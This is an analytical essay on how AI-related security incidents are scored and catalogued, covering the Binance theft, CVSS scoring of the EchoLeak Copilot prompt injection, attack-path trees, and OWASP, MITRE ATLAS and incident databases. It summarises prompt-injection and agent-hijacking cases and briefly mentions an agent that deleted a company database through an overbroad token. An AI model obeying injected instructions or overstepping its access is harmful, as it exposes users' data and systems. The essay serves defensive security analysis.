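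In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element in the theft was that the victim had an AI tool, not that the attacker did. Segal says none of the other steps "required a model". They were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

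Segal is right that most of these methods are old. Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX told Reuters that experts and officials had warned about fake job interviews for years. But Segal's list omits the Ethereum delegation, which made the theft much harder to stop and did not require AI. Binance was also not the first real case in which a victim's own AI may have let an attacker in. Cline's issue-reading agent probably let one in in February 2026, and the QUIETVAULT malware used AI tools already on its victims' computers to search for passwords. Segal's narrower claim, that this is the first *large* incident to raise the question publicly, is easier to defend. Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so it benefits from worry about fake interviews, though not obviously from this argument about AI tools.

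### What a severity score measures

Companies rarely describe a flaw by naming the properties it puts at risk. They usually publish a score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 of CVSS rates the possible loss of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*) as none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56), and combines them:

impact = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

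Because the formula multiplies what remains, each further loss adds less. One high rating gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91.

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot through an unopened email, has a published score of 9.3. In the vector, the list of ratings behind the score, Microsoft rates the loss of confidentiality as high, the loss of integrity as low and the loss of availability as none. The impact is therefore 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.657.

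CVSS then rates how easy the flaw is to exploit. According to the vector, an attacker can exploit EchoLeak over a network, with low complexity, without an account and without any action by the victim. Those ratings give the highest possible value for ease of exploitation, 3.89. The vector also marks the "scope" as changed, meaning a flaw in one component harms resources that another component is supposed to control. For such flaws, the formula converts the impact of 0.657 to 4.72, adds the 3.89 and multiplies the sum by 1.08. The result is 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

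The table shows how the score would change if Microsoft had made one rating differently.

| EchoLeak's ratings | Score |
|---|---|
| As published | 9.3 |
| No loss of integrity | 8.6 |
| Action by the victim required | 8.2 |
| Scope unchanged | 8.2 |
| High complexity | 7.5 |

Any one of these changes would lower EchoLeak's rating from "critical", which starts at 9.0, to "high", and at least two of them are reasonable. The attack altered Copilot's answer but no stored data, so a scorer could have recorded no loss of integrity, as the official assessment of Copirate 365 did. A scorer could also have counted the employee's question to Copilot as an action by the victim.

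CVSS does not score authorisation as an impact. Authorisation affects the score only indirectly, through the ratings for scope and for whether the attacker needs an account. If Copilot had followed the attacker's instructions in EchoLeak without revealing or changing anything, authorisation would still have failed, but all three impact ratings, and therefore the whole score, would have been zero. Scorers avoid this result by rating what an attacker could go on to do. With an agent, that depends on which tools each customer has connected to it.

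The amount of money at stake does not affect the basic score either. A flaw that lets a stranger sign transfers has a high impact on integrity whether the wallet holds $6,000 or $6 billion. An organisation can adjust the score for its own use by giving more weight to the properties it cares about, but the published score stays the same.

### Scoring one attack or the whole path

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) cites a finding by Bahar and Wazan that CVSS 3.1 ratings vary too little when scorers apply them to single attacks on language models. This suggests that CVSS also may not distinguish well between such attacks. The lack of variation is unsurprising, because the formula uses three levels for each of three properties and can produce only ten different impact values. Many attacks on models also share the same ratings for how easy they are to carry out, because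 the attacker only has to send text over a network.

CVSS also has no place for a success rate, the main difference between one prompt injection and another. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, tested attacks on Gemma-3-4B, a small model that was judging other models' answers. The attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against the model alone and 19.3% against a committee of seven models. That large improvement could at most move the CVSS complexity rating from low to high, and might not change it at all.

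Nagaraja and Bahsi replied to the criticism in March 2026 by scoring whole attack paths. Their example is an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians using health records. For each of three possible attacker goals (interfering with treatment, leaking records and cutting off access), they draw a tree of the steps that could lead to it. Some steps are alternatives, some must all happen, and some must happen in a certain order.

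In Nagaraja and Bahsi's simplest tree, the attacker wants to leak records. The attacker must first control the channel that carries prompts, either as a malicious user or by intercepting someone else's traffic, and must then inject a prompt. They give each step CVSS ratings for how easy it is, based on a known flaw of a similar kind or, where none exists, on a stated assumption. The impact comes from reaching the goal, so they count it once for the whole path. They then assign defences to particular steps, recalculate how easy each path is, and compare sets of defences by cost.

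How much a defence helps depends on the paths open to the attacker. Suppose an attack needs three steps in a row, and each succeeds half the time, independently of the others. The attack succeeds one time in eight. A defence that cuts one step's chance of success to one in ten reduces this to one in 40, but it may achieve almost nothing if the attacker can go around that step. In the healthcare example, ordinary break-ins, attacks on the model and prompt injections often led through the same few points, so a defence at one of those points could block several kinds of attack.

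This is a better way to think about a system than a list of separate scores, but it does not fully answer Bahar and Wazan's objection. If attacks on the model all get similar CVSS ratings, differences between paths must come mostly from the ordinary steps around those attacks. That may often be correct. In Clinejection, for example, a shared cache let an attacker who controlled a minor agent take control of a software release. But the ratings for the model's own steps remain partly guesswork, and the healthcare assistant is a theoretical example that nobody has compared with real break-ins.

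The Binance theft fits the path view well. Scored alone, the June incident would look minor, since Binance replaced the computer and the attackers kept only some knowledge of who did what. That knowledge may have helped them choose which computers to take over in October. The path also shows that a defence would have helped most at the signing service, because however the attackers got in, they needed it to accept transactions from outside the normal withdrawal process. Binance is now reviewing which transactions its signing rules cover. Such a point is harder to find before an attack, when defenders have to consider all the paths that nobody has used yet.

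### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS add

The software security foundation OWASP publishes a list of ten risks for LLM applications and another for agents. These lists sort problems mainly by the weakness behind them, such as prompt injection or giving an agent more power than it needs. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the non-profit MITRE, sorts them by what the attacker does at each stage. The four properties sort them by what fails. One attack can therefore fit into all three systems.

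The table compares how the lists treat three matters that the four properties leave out.

| Matter | OWASP's lists | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Misinformation, and abuse of a person's trust in an agent | Phishing and impersonation |
| Money lost | Unbounded consumption, which includes running up a victim's bill | Cost harvesting and financial harm |
| Responsibility | No entry | No entry |

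OWASP's entries on deception cover people who believe an AI system's output. They fit a false security warning in an email summary, but not the fake recruiters at Binance, who were human as far as anyone knows. ATLAS can record the recruiters as impersonation. Both frameworks have labels for types of financial loss but no measure of its size, so a wasted $50 and a stolen $6.3 billion could carry the same label.

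Neither assigns responsibility. OWASP's entry on excessive agency comes closest, because it directs attention to whoever gave the agent its powers. That would help with the deleted company database, where a token allowed far more than the work required, but less with the Hugging Face intrusion, where the hardest question is what OpenAI should have done after the first warnings.

Attacks can also be misclassified under these systems. Intrinsec, a security company that matches real and experimental attacks to ATLAS, lists a technique for destroying data through an agent's tools, but it files the deleted database partly under a technique for collecting data from AI services. It files macOS.Gaslight, the malware full of fake error messages, under a code it labels "Perception Manipulation". In ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary attacks, that code means phishing for information. Someone who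 counted attacks by these codes would get both cases wrong.

### How good the record of incidents is

Intrinsec's collection is still useful, because it separates research from real incidents. It contains 36 cases, 16 of them research and 20 real.

| Type of threat | Research cases | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 2 | 4 |
| Abuse of an agent's tools | 3 | 3 |
| Stolen or exhausted computing power | 0 | 3 |
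| Indirect prompt injection | 3 | 2 |
| Too much access | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary flaws in surrounding software | 1 | 2 |
| Leaks through logs and transcripts | 0 | 2 |
| Leaked system prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Copying a model through its public service | 0 | 1 |
| Poisoned knowledge bases | 2 | 0 |
| Direct prompt injection | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe handling of a model's output | 5 | 0 |

The research column adds up to 20 because some cases appear under more than one heading. Intrinsec concludes that the most important risks lie in supply chains and agents' tools, where it found the most cases. But it chose the cases from public reports that it considered outstanding and relevant, so the totals partly reflect what people publish and what Intrinsec finds interesting.

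The word "real" also covers very different events. Of the three real incidents under agents' tools, the deleted database had no attacker, and another was the security firm AIR's experiment with a skill that it later made malicious. Only the malicious OpenClaw skills were a criminal campaign, and Intrinsec notes that they are also a supply-chain problem. Intrinsec counts Agentjacking as research, although that test, like AIR's, affected people or organisations outside the laboratory.

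The headings on direct injection, indirect injection, excessive access and agents' tools include seven real incidents. Two had no attacker, and a third was AIR's experiment. The other four were the planted recommendations, macOS.Gaslight, the OpenClaw skills and a set of 16 browser extensions, and in each of them somebody outside security research was acting for their own benefit. The extensions posed as helpers for ChatGPT and stole login sessions so that attackers could read the victims' conversations. The four properties describe this case easily, since authentication failed, then confidentiality, and the model did nothing wrong.

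Selective disclosure is the first source of distortion in the record. Researchers publish attacks that work, usually after the vendor has fixed the flaw, and have little reason to write about those that fail. Criminals do not publish their successes, and victims often prefer to say nothing. Binance could hardly stay silent, because anyone could see the transfers on public blockchains. Segal points out that an employee who downloads malware during a secret job interview cannot report it without admitting to job hunting. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but the motive to hide such an incident exists in any company, and it would make reports late and incomplete. Segal suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees for such reports.

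Commercial interest affects which cases people investigate and how they describe them. For 12 of the 16 cases under those four headings, Intrinsec's source is a company that sells security products, if Microsoft counts as one. Such companies have the staff and data to find attacks, and much of the record would not exist without them. They also gain when a threat sounds new, and names like Agentjacking and GeminiJack help make it sound that way. Victims also have an interest in how an attack is described. Binance calls the theft "highly sophisticated", which is partly true, but the description also makes it easier to excuse how one engineer's stolen token was enough to get an attacker near the wallets.

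Counts of detections have a different weakness. Check Point, for example, publishes figures on how often its customers' staff send AI services prompts that risk leaking sensitive data. These prompts do not necessarily leak data, and the figure can rise because Check Point gains customers or changes its detection rules. Binance reports that it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. This is good evidence that attackers were persistent, but it covers only the attempts that Binance noticed, so it cannot show what share of all attempts succeeded.

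Media attention can change what a case appears to be about. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames vibe coding, the practice of having AI write software from plain requests, although the body of the article describes the fake interviews accurately. The only link to vibe coding is the AI tool that the first engineer wanted to install in June, and Binance replaced that engineer's computer months before the theft. The attackers got back in through the computer of an engineer who was completing a job assignment.

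Public incident databases have the same problem because they rely heavily on the press. Editors at the AI Incident Database sort published reports by event, and the OECD's monitor collects incidents from news articles automatically. A rise in either count may therefore reflect more incidents, more reporters covering AI, or more headlines that mention it. Unlike the four properties and OWASP's lists, the AI Incident Database names the alleged developer of a system, the organisation that used it and those it harmed, so readers can look up who may be responsible.

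Databases like these support claims that a kind of attack has happened, but they cannot show how common it is. That would require knowing how many systems were exposed, for how long, and how many attacks went unreported. Whether a case counts at all can also depend on a missing detail. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that Binance has hired three security firms to review its procedures. If the firms find that the attackers used the AI tool only as a convenient way to reach colleagues' computers, the theft will count as an ordinary break-in, but if they find a prompt injection, it will be by far the most expensive one on record.
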